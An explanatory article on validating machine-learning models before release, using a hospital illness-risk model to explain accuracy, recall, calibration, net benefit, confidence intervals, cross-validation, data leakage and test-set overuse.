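# Validating Machine-Learning Models Before Deployment: What Accuracy, Stability, Bias and Sensitivity Checks Can and Cannot Establish

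## What it means to validate a model before release

A machine-learning model is software that turns an input, such as a patient's record or a typed question, into an output, such as a risk score or an answer. Its developers choose only the general form of the rule that links the two, and a computer fits the details to examples. Validation means gathering evidence, before and during use, on whether the model performs as its intended use requires, and where it does not.

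### Training on examples

A hospital may want to predict which newly admitted patients will become seriously ill during their stay. With ordinary software, a doctor and a programmer would agree on a rule, such as "flag anyone over 70 with a heart rate above 110", and the programmer would code it. The rule may be bad, but anyone can read it, and a tester can check the program against it line by line.

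A simple learned model starts from a formula with blanks in it:

s = b + w₁ × age + w₂ × heart rate + w₃ × blood pressure

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The second line only converts s to a value between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability. Training fills in the four blanks, b, w₁, w₂ and w₃, which engineers call parameters. The computer applies the formula to thousands of past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows, measures how far the computed risks are from what happened, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the total error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The resulting parameters determine the risk the model computes for a 43-year-old with a slow pulse, so that risk comes from the data on past patients rather than from anyone's decision.

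A doctor could read the formula with four parameters and object to it. Large language models, which developers train to continue a text, have billions of parameters, and a person learns very little from reading them. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program always meets its specification) is "not generally achievable" for large models, and that test results will often show tendencies or likelihoods. Developers therefore learn how a model behaves mainly by running it on cases and counting the results. *Measure*, a chapter of NIST's advice on managing AI risk, adds that models also differ from traditional software because they depend on training data. If the hospital's old records contain a systematic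 error, the error passes into the model's behaviour without leaving a faulty line of code to find.

### Tuning, verification, monitoring

Training leaves some choices open. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, separates the regular parameters, which an algorithm fits, from "meta-parameters", which the analyst selects, such as the number of components in a statistical model. To make these choices, developers train several variants and compare them on cases outside the training data. That is why they usually divide their data into three sets. The standard definitions come from a 1996 book by Ripley, as Walston, Seki and colleagues recount in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (2024):

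- The training set serves to fit the parameters.
- The validation set serves to tune the remaining choices.
- The test set serves only to assess the finished model.

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) compares training data to a student's study guide and validation data to practice tests. In this analogy, the test set is the exam. Validation data cannot also serve as the test set, because developers have already used it to choose the best-scoring variant of the model, and part of that variant's lead is luck with those particular cases.

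So a "validation set" is used to build a model, and a model can score well on one without having been validated. In medicine, however, validation has long meant the final test of a finished model. Walston and colleagues give the example of a well-known 2016 paper on detecting diabetic eye disease, which used "tuning set" and "validation set" for what engineers call the validation set and the test set. A team that later reproduced the study had to say it was switching the names back. *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for medical researchers, includes a translation table in which the engineers' "test set" corresponds to the biostatisticians' "validation data". "Tuning set" is the safer name for the middle set because neither field can misread it.

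In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers not to use "validation" for training and tuning. The agency reserves the word for objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. This guidance is still a draft, but finalising it is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

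In classical statistics, Camacho explains, a model is valid if its parameters are stable and statistically significant, meaning that they would not change dramatically under expected variations in the input and are unlikely to be the product of pure chance. In machine learning, a model is valid if it keeps performing well on new, independent data from the population of interest. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose two blood tests measure nearly the same thing. Retraining may shift most of the weight from one test to the other while barely changing the predictions, so the parameters are unstable but the model is as useful as before. Conversely, age may have a small, steady and highly significant effect on risk, but a model built on age alone would still fail to identify most of the patients who fall ill. Performance on new data is the relevant standard for deciding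 whether to release a model, although unstable parameters can be a reason to examine it more closely.

Validating a model means checking that it suits its purpose, whereas verifying it means checking that it matches its specification. If a hospital's contract requires a score within two seconds, computed from thirty named fields, the supplier can verify that without visiting a ward. To validate the model, someone has to know who reads the score, at what hour, and what they do next. NIST makes the same distinction, saying that validation requires insight into the user of the system and verification does not. A model can meet every clause of its contract and still be useless because its warnings arrive after the doctors have begun treatment. The terminology remains unsettled, even among the people who write standards. When NIST published a new draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for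 Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026, the first item on which it invited comment was the meaning of testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

Monitoring means watching a released model for signs that it has stopped working. Bankers count it as part of validation. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, describe three components under SR 11-7, the older US guidance on model risk (SR 26-2 is the newer text): a review of whether the model's design and data make sense, an analysis of its outcomes, and ongoing monitoring. Including monitoring makes sense because evaluation results become outdated as patients, equipment and record-keeping habits change. As Pandey put it in *Your ML model passed every test* (2026), a model validated today is "validated for today". It is still useful to distinguish monitoring from the checks made before release. Those checks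 use old cases to forecast how the model will perform, and a failure at that stage takes up some of the developers' time. Monitoring uses real outcomes, so by the time it reveals a failure, the model may already have harmed a patient.

### Four checks and one example

Developers usually run four kinds of check before release. An accuracy check compares the model's outputs with the recorded answers for the test cases to find how often, and in what ways, they differ. A stability check measures how much the model or its scores change when developers retrain it or draw a different sample, or as time passes. A bias check compares errors or outcomes between groups of people. A sensitivity check alters the inputs, the thresholds or the wording of a request and measures how much the output changes.

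Three of these names are easy to misread. "Bias" here means a systematic difference between groups, but statisticians use it to mean that estimates are too high or too low on average. The FDA's definition is broader than the one used here and covers any tendency to produce systematically incorrect results, whether for all of the intended patients or for a subset. A model that overstated everyone's risk by the same amount would be biased under the FDA's definition but might still pass a comparison between groups.

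In medicine, "sensitivity" is the share of ill people whom a test finds, which machine learning calls recall. Here it means the effect of small input changes on a model's predictions, as in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). A doctor wants high sensitivity in the medical sense but may be alarmed to find a risk score that jumps when a pulse reading changes by one beat. "Stability" can refer to the fitted parameters, the predictions after retraining, a score from one test sample to the next, or performance over the years, so a claim that a model "is stable" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these is meant.

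Suppose the hospital tests its finished model on 10,000 past patients, 500 of whom fell ill. The model flags every patient whose computed risk exceeds a threshold, and the hospital compares the flags with who fell ill.

| | Fell ill | Did not fall ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 (true positives) | 650 (false alarms) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 150 (misses) | 8,850 (correct negatives) | 9,000 |
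| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model was right about 350 + 8,850 = 9,200 patients, or 92%. If the hospital required at least 90%, the model would pass.

### From "it passed" to "it is fit to release"

Passing validation means that the model performed well enough on 10,000 people whose outcomes the hospital already knew. Concluding from this that the model is fit to release for use on future patients requires five premises, which the later sections test.

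1. The score is precise enough. Another 10,000 patients would have produced a somewhat different table, and the hospital needs that difference to be too small to change its decision.
2. The test cases played no part in building the model. If some of them helped to fit the parameters, choose the settings or prepare the data, the 92% partly reflects patterns peculiar to these patients.
3. The cases met in use resemble the test cases. Next year's patients, and the machines and staff that record their data, have to be enough like last year's.
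4. The metric and the labels record what matters for everyone affected. The figure of 92% counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, takes the entry in the record as the truth about who fell ill, and pools all patients into one number.
5. The model behaves in use as it did under test, and its use does not change what it predicts. The second half is easy to overlook. If a flag leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the record will show a false alarm.

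The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If the hospital were 90% confident of each, and its doubts were unrelated, it could be only about 59% confident of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice the doubts will overlap, so this figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts add up. If a premise is false, the test result no longer gives the hospital a reason to think the model is good, though that doesn't prove the model is bad. Even if all five hold, someone still has to judge whether finding 350 of 500 ill patients, with 650 false alarms, is good enough and better than what the ward does now.

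Hutchinson and colleagues reconstructed a similar chain, with six links, from the habits of machine-learning researchers. It begins with the wish to understand how a model will interact with the people and systems around it, and ends with a single accuracy figure. To get from one to the other, an evaluator has to assume the following:

- Only consequences matter.
- The surroundings reduce to inputs, predictions and correct answers.
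- The inputs can be ignored once the model has made its prediction.
- Effects on different people fit on one numerical scale.
- All errors are equally bad.
- Accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use.

They also reviewed 195 papers with model evaluations, published at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 175 used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Only 26 reported error bars or any other measure of variation. Most of those researchers wanted to know whether one learning method beats another, and a test on similar data is reasonable for that purpose. A hospital needs to know how well a model will work on its own wards, but it adopts the researchers' testing habits along with their software.

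None of the five premises corresponds to the assumption that only consequences matter, which limits the whole exercise. A model could satisfy all five and still rely on records that patients never agreed to share, or on labels from badly paid workers. Hutchinson and colleagues want evaluators to examine how a model was made as well as what it does, but nothing in the hospital's table would prompt anyone to ask how it was made.

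## What an accuracy score measures

### Four scores from one table

The hospital's model flagged 350 of the 500 patients who fell ill and 650 of the 9,500 who did not. Four common scores come straight from those counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all patients the model got right: 9,200 / 10,000 = 92%.
- Recall, the share of ill patients it flagged: 350 / 500 = 70%.
- Precision, the share of flagged patients who fell ill: 350 / 1,000 = 35%.
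- The false-positive rate, the share of healthy patients it flagged: 650 / 9,500 = 6.8%.

A program that labelled every patient "healthy" would find none of the 500 ill patients, yet its accuracy would be 9,500 / 10,000 = 95%, three points higher than the model's. Accuracy here mostly reflects how the model classifies patients who stay healthy, because only one in twenty falls ill.

The review *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* lists a diabetes model by Riveros Perez and Avella-Molano with an accuracy of 84.97% and a recall of 11.62%. The model correctly classified 98.08% of the people without diabetes. If all three figures describe the same test set, about 15% of the people in it had diabetes, and answering "no diabetes" every time would have been about 84.8% accurate. The model was about a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than that,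 and it missed almost nine in ten of the people with diabetes. Camacho makes it a rule to report such a baseline next to every score.

A different weakness of precision is that it depends on how common the illness is, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, points out. Suppose the hospital moves the same model to a ward where only 1% of patients fall ill, and its recall and false-positive rate don't change. Among 10,000 patients, the model would flag 70 of the 100 ill ones and about 677 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so precision would drop from 35% to about 9%.

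### Ranking patients and stating their risk

All four scores depend on where the hospital sets the threshold for a flag. Two further measures use the risks themselves.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The hospital's table gives only one point on that curve, so computing AUC requires each patient's predicted risk.

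Calibration is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 fall ill. The two properties can come apart, as with these two models and six patients:

| Patient | Fell ill? | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 9% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 8% |
| 3 | No | 60% | 6% |
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 5% |
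| 5 | No | 30% | 3% |
| 6 | No | 20% | 2% |

There are nine ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one. Both models order eight of these pairs correctly and fail only on patients 3 and 4, so both have an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89. But model A's risks add up to 3.3 expected illnesses and model B's to 0.33, when three people fell ill. A doctor who used model B and treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat nobody. Conversely, a model that assigns every patient in the hospital a risk of 5% is calibrated, because 5% do fall ill, but its AUC is 0.5.

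Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real case. ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on 5,909 patients, and a later study tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Its AUC was 0.91. There were also 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied, so it ranked the women well and understated their risk. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes the same combination as a recurring theme when medical models reach new settings. A correct total would not have settled the matter either, because a model can overstate low risks and understate high ones by amounts that cancel. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want a plot of observed frequency against stated risk. (Even a good plot for all patients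 can conceal poor calibration within groups, a matter for the bias checks.)

Researchers disagree about how useful AUC is. Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that it helps anyone judge an application, because it averages over thresholds that nobody will use, and they prefer precision and recall at several thresholds. Camacho objects that AUC is erratic when positives are rare, citing ten simulated test sets of 1,000 cases in which it ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 with 30% positives, but from 0.77 to 0.89 with 1%. This second objection seems to be mostly about sample size, since 1% of 1,000 is only ten positive cases, and any measure that depends on so few will vary widely between test sets. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC only as a measure of ranking, which seems the right use of it, and add that no AUC value shows that a model is useful.

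### Where the threshold goes

Lowering the threshold flags more patients, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. How far to go depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose that treating someone who would have fallen ill brings a benefit B, and treating someone who would have stayed well does harm H. For a patient with risk p, treatment is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p / (1 − p) > H / B.

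A threshold of 10% therefore implies that H / B is 1/9, so the doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. For ADNEX, the decision is between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries disagree about the threshold in a way that statistics can't resolve, putting it anywhere from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

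Maximising accuracy means flagging only patients whose risk is above 50%, because flagging a patient with risk p is correct with probability p and not flagging them is correct with probability 1 − p. In a hospital where 5% of patients fall ill, that may be hardly anyone. This threshold is right if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, which is rare in medicine.

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, giving a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 79%. Van Calster and colleagues then corrected its probabilities, which had been too low. The correction improved the calibration plot and raised recall but lowered accuracy, so a team looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. Accuracy fell because the higher probabilities put more women over the threshold, and accuracy gives an extra unnecessary operation the same weight as an extra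 cancer found.

Net benefit is a score that includes the costs. With threshold t and N patients,

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

For ADNEX this gives 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman gives 0.43 and for none gives 0, so the model's lead over operating on everyone is small, about 1.4 extra true positives per 100 women. If the hospital's threshold was also 10%, its model has a net benefit of 0.028, compared with −0.056 for flagging everyone and 0 for always answering "healthy". The model now ranks above "always healthy", the reverse of their order by accuracy, and it does so whenever a miss is worse than about 1.9 false alarms (650 / 350). There was a similar reversal in Camacho's simulation, where 1% of cases were positive. The classifier made between 112 and 135 errors per 1,000 cases, against about ten for "always negative",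 but it did better once a miss counted as much as 100 false alarms.

Recall matters most where a missed case is deadly and checking a flagged case is cheap, and precision where each flag takes up a nurse's time or a bed, and these are scarce. Stated probabilities matter most when a doctor will weigh them for each patient.

### How much of a score is luck

To see how far the counts might have differed with another 10,000 patients, treat each case as the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "right" with an unknown probability θ. One toss, scored 1 or 0, has variance θ(1 − θ). The average of N independent tosses has variance θ(1 − θ) / N, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and θ. When N is large, the central limit theorem says that such averages follow a bell curve, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of θ. Nobody knows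 θ, so testers put the measured score p in its place:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

| Score | Measured | N | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 10,000 | 0.27 | 91.5% to 92.5% |
| Precision | 35% | 1,000 | 1.5 | 32% to 38% |
| Recall | 70% | 500 | 2.0 | 66% to 74% |

Accuracy is uncertain by about plus or minus half a percentage point and recall by about four points, because recall is calculated from only the 500 ill patients. The model comfortably meets a requirement of 90% accuracy. If the hospital had required 68% recall, the test could not have settled whether the model met it. Halving the width of the recall interval would take four times as many ill patients, or 40,000 patients in all. The intervals account only for chance in which patients were sampled, not for any change in the patients.

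### Small tests and related questions

Tests of language models are often much smaller. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists one of 15 problems from a mathematics competition, one of 75 machine-learning contests, and one of about 300 research-level mathematics problems spread over 23 categories. Researchers still mostly report the results without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for adding them.

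The usual formula is unreliable at these sizes. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, then p(1 − p) = 0 and the interval is 100% plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs past 100%. To see how often the intervals fail, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy. The nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on the smaller tests.

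They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, already uses for its error bars. It keeps every θ for which the measured score would be unsurprising, working out the standard error from θ and not from the score. With z = 1.96 the limits are

[ p + z²/2N ± z √( (p(1 − p) + z²/4N) / N ) ] / (1 + z²/N).

For 20 right out of 20 this gives 84% to 100%. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the answers; here it runs from 84% to 99.9%. (How to bound a kind of failure that never occurred in testing is a question for the section on rare failures.)

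Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula is fine when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how large N has to be, and that the alternatives have no disadvantage on large tests. The hospital's figures support the second point, since Wilson's interval for recall is 65.8% to 73.9%, almost the same as before.

Related questions can reduce coverage by far more than 2.5 points, because the formula assumes independent cases. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used families of school mathematics problems, each made up of variations on one template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual intervals stayed as narrow as before, so the nominal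 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74, which makes the factor 7.7, so those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Programming tasks from the same code repository were far less alike (ρ around 0.04), so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones. The hospital would face the same problem if its 10,000 "patients" were really 10,000 admissions, with some people admitted many times.

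### Cross-validation

The hospital could afford to keep 10,000 patients out of training. A clinic with 1,000 records may not want to give up any, and cross-validation lets it use every record for both purposes:

1. Divide the 1,000 cases at random into ten parts, called folds, of 100 cases each.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a model on the other 900 cases, including any selection or rescaling of the inputs.
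3. Run that model on the 100 cases set aside and record its errors.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds, training a new model each time.
5. Average the errors over all 1,000 cases.

The clinic would then normally train a final model on all 1,000 cases and release it. The score therefore comes from ten earlier models that nobody will use, and the released model itself has not been tested.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation score estimates the average error of models trained on other data sets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. Once the inputs are fixed, the score is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, so the clinic could not tell from the score if it happened to get an unusually bad fit.

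A second difficulty is that the usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow. Each case helps to train nine models and to test the tenth, so the errors in different folds are correlated, which the formula ignores. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Bates and colleagues correct this with "nested" cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure on further subsets to measure how much its result varies. This requires fitting a great many models, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the computation for one family of models. Camacho uses the same name for another technique, in which an inner round of cross-validation chooses the settings and an outer round tests the result, so anyone reporting "nested cross-validation"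 should specify which technique they used.

A comparison between two models can be unreliable even when each model's own score is reliable. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, studied two versions of the Lasso, a standard regression method, with slightly different settings. Cross-validation gave valid confidence intervals for each version's error but far too narrow ones for the difference between them. More training data does not fix this, because the two versions' predictions become nearly the same and the small real difference shrinks too fast relative to the noise from retraining. This matters because choosing between near-identical variants is one of the main uses of cross-validation.

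### One model, or the procedure that makes models

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) makes precise the distinction behind the clinic's trouble. The error of a fitted model is how often that model is wrong on new cases. The error of a training procedure is the average of this rate over all the training sets of size n that could have been drawn. A hospital about to release a model needs to know the model's error. A researcher recommending a method needs to know the procedure's error, and so does a hospital that plans to retrain every year without testing again.

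Luo and Barber prove that the error of a procedure is very hard to certify. Someone has N labelled cases and wants to show that a procedure, trained on n cases, has an average error below a limit τ. The theorem has four conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from one population, about which the tester assumes nothing more.
- The tester treats the procedure as a black box. They may run it any finite number of times, on real, resampled or invented data, and study the models that come out, but they cannot reason from its code.
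- The loss per case has an upper limit, as it does when answers are simply right or wrong, and the inputs or outcomes can take infinitely many values. (With no upper limit on the loss, the result is worse still: no valid test does better than chance.)
- The test is valid for every procedure and every population. If the true average error is τ or more, the test passes the procedure with probability at most α, say 5%.

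Then a good procedure, with true average error R below τ, passes with probability at most

α × [ 1 + (τ − R) / (R_max − τ) ]^(N/n),

where R_max is the error of the worst possible model. (The exact statement has a slightly larger number in place of τ, and the difference vanishes as N grows.)

Suppose the inputs fully determine a yes-or-no outcome, both answers are equally common, and we test only whether a procedure beats coin-tossing, so τ = 0.5. For a perfect procedure, R = 0 and the bracket equals 2. If N is barely larger than n, the perfect procedure passes about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a useless one. Raising the perfect procedure's pass rate to 80% takes at least four times as many cases as one training run uses. Realistic margins require far more. Certifying that the error is below 10% when it is really 8%, with the same 80% chance of success, takes more than 100 times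 n cases, so a hospital that trains on 10,000 patients would need over a million.

The reason is that N cases supply only about N/n separate training runs of n cases each. The ten models in cross-validation share most of their training data, so comparing them shows little about how the procedure would behave on a different set, such as one containing an unusual record that distorts the result. Luo and Barber also analyse a crude test that splits the data into separate batches, trains one model on each and tests each model on a single new case. In some settings this test comes close to the bound, so more sophisticated resampling could improve on it only slightly.

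Stability, meaning that the model barely changes when one training case changes, doesn't help unless the procedure is so stable that nearly every training set yields a model with the same error. In that case, testing one model answers both questions. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) surveys what cross-validation can deliver when stability assumptions hold. The theorem is compatible with those results and with using cross-validation as a rough estimate. It shows that, when data are limited, no test can offer a guarantee without assumptions about the procedure or the population and still have a good chance of passing a good procedure.

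The theorem does not apply to a held-out test of a fitted model. Once training has ended, the model is a fixed rule, and the held-out cases are fresh draws that had no part in making it. Each case is an independent trial with the same chance of a correct prediction, so the interval of 91.5% to 92.5% holds however complicated the model is and however erratic the training procedure was. The interval's precision depends on the number of test cases, not the number of training runs. However, the interval applies only to that one model. If the developers then retrain on all the data to make use of the test cases, they release an untested model.

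### The case for one number, and what it hides

Researchers comparing learning methods on a shared task have good reasons to keep using a single accuracy figure, despite its faults. Teams that use the same test set can compare their results at a glance. Once the labels exist, the figure takes little computation, and a sceptic can check it by recounting. Relying on one figure also limits a developer's freedom to choose a measure after seeing the results. Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 performance measures, and a developer who could pick any of them at that stage would probably find a flattering one.

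For a hospital the figure is a poor summary, and the six assumptions that Hutchinson and colleagues found behind it help to locate the trouble. Each one removes something from view:

| Assumption | What drops out of view | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Only consequences matter | How developers made the model, and duties owed whatever the results | Whether patients had any say before a program began to rank them |
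| The surroundings reduce to inputs, predictions and correct answers | People's reactions to the model, and disputes over what the correct answer is | Nurses who learn to ignore flags; two doctors who would record one patient differently |
| The inputs no longer matter after the prediction | Errors concentrated among one kind of case | Most of the 150 misses might come from a single ward |
| Effects on different people fit one scale | Harms that differ in kind | A night of needless tests set against a late transfer to intensive care |
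| All errors are equally bad | Unequal costs | A doctor might accept nine false alarms to catch one illness |
| Test accuracy equals accuracy in use | Changes in patients and records | A new laboratory machine that reads slightly higher |

Better metrics remove only some of these assumptions. Net benefit avoids the fifth but still relies on the rest, including the assumption that a benefit to one patient and a harm to another can go into the same sum. Hutchinson and colleagues note that more elaborate evaluations are also limited: a test on shifted data may address only the last assumption, and a comparison of recall between groups only the third and fifth. Where an assumption is unavoidable, they advise stating it and adding evidence of another kind. Even a few comments from people the model affects can help, and the hospital could collect those from its nurses in an afternoon.

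## Whether the test data stand for the data of use

The hospital's accuracy interval of 91.5% to 92.5% holds for new patients from the same source as the 10,000 test patients, provided that no test patient's data were used to build the model. Leakage, where the training or test data contain information that the model would not have in real use, violates the second premise behind a release. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use, violates the third. The test score can look excellent despite either problem.

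### How the answers get into a test

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sort leakage into eight types. Most of what a hospital is likely to meet comes under four headings:

- Duplicates. The same record, or the same person, appears in both the training set and the test set, so the model can score well by remembering. One study predicted gene mutations from tissue images and had images of the same patients on both sides.
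- Preprocessing before the split. Developers use the whole file to fill gaps, rescale columns or choose inputs, and only afterwards set the test cases aside.
- Records from the future. Developers train on this year's patients and test on last year's, or a note that a doctor wrote on Thursday counts as known on Monday.
- Features that encode the answer. A model for predicting high blood pressure had blood-pressure drugs among its inputs.

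(The full list also covers test sets that misrepresent the population of interest, which many statisticians would file under distribution shift.)

### A locker number that predicts illness

Suppose the hospital's file includes each patient's locker number. The number has nothing to do with illness, and each one occurs exactly twice. Thousands of different numbers are awkward for a simple formula, so a developer replaces each number with the share of that locker's users who fell ill, a standard technique called target encoding. The developer computes the shares from the whole file and then sets aside 10,000 test patients, 500 of whom fell ill.

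Each test patient's own outcome now makes up half of one of that patient's inputs. Everyone who fell ill has a share of at least 50%. A healthy patient has a share of 50% if the other user of the locker fell ill, which happens 5% of the time, and otherwise 0%. A model that flags every patient with a share of 50% or more gets this table:

| | Fell ill | Did not fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 475 |
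| Not flagged | 0 | 9,025 |

Recall is 100% and accuracy is just over 95%. The AUC is about 0.98 because ranking by share orders every pair correctly except ties at 50%, which make up 4.75% of all pairs and count as half.

For a new patient, the share can come only from earlier users of the locker. Ill and healthy patients then get high shares equally often, and the AUC is 0.5. Adding more test patients from the same file would only have narrowed the interval around 0.98, without exposing the problem.

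Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran a similar test on eight real and synthetic data sets, adding a meaningless category with about five cases per value. Computing the shares before the split raised the AUC by 2.4 points on average. In a follow-up with logistic regression, the gain was 5.9 points with two cases per value and 0.6 with fifty, because one case's outcome counts for less in a larger average. These gains are much smaller than in the locker example, partly because Sharma's models also had useful inputs and often scored close to the maximum without the leak.

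### Which leaks do the most damage

Sharma compared 600 leaky runs with clean runs on the same splits. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised AUC by 1.5 points, and choosing the inputs using the test labels raised it by 1.9. Rescaling columns or filling in missing values with averages from the whole file made almost no difference. An average over 10,000 patients is close to an average over 7,500 of them, and it carries no information about who fell ill.

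Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found much the same ordering on 2,047 data sets. Rescaling and similar steps never raised the AUC by more than half a point, whereas picking the best of several models by their test scores raised it by four points on average. Roth concludes that textbooks emphasize the leak that matters least. Leakage from choosing inputs was harmless on typical data, but produced a gain of 1.8 points where columns were numerous relative to rows. This would explain the apparent disagreement with Sharma, who added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each data set. This leak is therefore a greater risk for a genetics laboratory with thousands of genes per patient than for a ward with thirty vital signs.

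Both studies mostly split ordinary tables at random, which hides any leakage of later data into training. On 14 data sets with genuine dates, Roth found that ignoring the order of events added 2.3 points to the score, an effect that only a split by date would reveal.

Sharma's rule is to split the data first and then fit every step on the training part alone. This would have prevented the locker error but not the problem with blood-pressure drugs, which are already in the raw record. To catch that, someone who knows the ward has to go through the inputs and ask when and why staff fill in each one.

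### Leakage in published research

In 2022 Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 papers from 17 scientific fields that reported errors in their fields' use of machine learning. The papers covered 329 affected studies, and leakage occurred in every field. The count was 294 in the version published in 2023. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. In law, for example, reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 studies.

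The counts don't give a rate for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported errors. They regard their total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the articles, not the code. Some of the counts have also changed. For one radiology review, the 2022 survey listed 62 of 62 studies as affected, while the later list has 16.

Their own case study shows more clearly how such errors go undetected. Political scientists had reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, the kind of formula that the hospital uses. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the code of the four studies that made this comparison and found leakage in all of them. With the errors corrected, the complex models had no substantial advantage. No reader could have found any of these errors from the articles alone, and a hospital that has only a supplier's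 validation report is in the same position. Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to complete an information sheet on which they argue, for each type of leakage, that their model is free of it. Later work has measured the effects of leakage, as Sharma and Roth do, and developed ways to detect it automatically. Roth mentions a 2025 tool that traces data through analysis code and whose warnings were correct 93% of the time.

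### Wearing out a test set

Information from a test set can also leak into a model when developers use the set to choose between variants. Suppose the hospital's developers make 20 variants of the model, each with a true recall of exactly 70%, and try them all on the same 500 ill patients. The standard error of each measured recall is about two percentage points, and the highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre. The developers would therefore pick a variant with a measured recall of about 74%, though it is no better than the others. The real effect would be smaller, because variants of one model tend to miss the same patients. Choosing a variant this way uses the test set for tuning, which leaves the hospital without separate data for testing.

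The effect shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. In Roth's experiments, reporting the best result from several random starting points for training added 4.5 points of AUC on average, but the gain disappeared by 5,000 cases. The strict remedy is to use a test set once. Roth also describes a less strict remedy, the "reusable holdout" that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, which limits how much each look at the test data can reveal.

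Public benchmarks are an extreme case, because thousands of teams use the same test to choose their methods. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that had been in use for years. They followed the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and paying workers to confirm what each one showed. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points.

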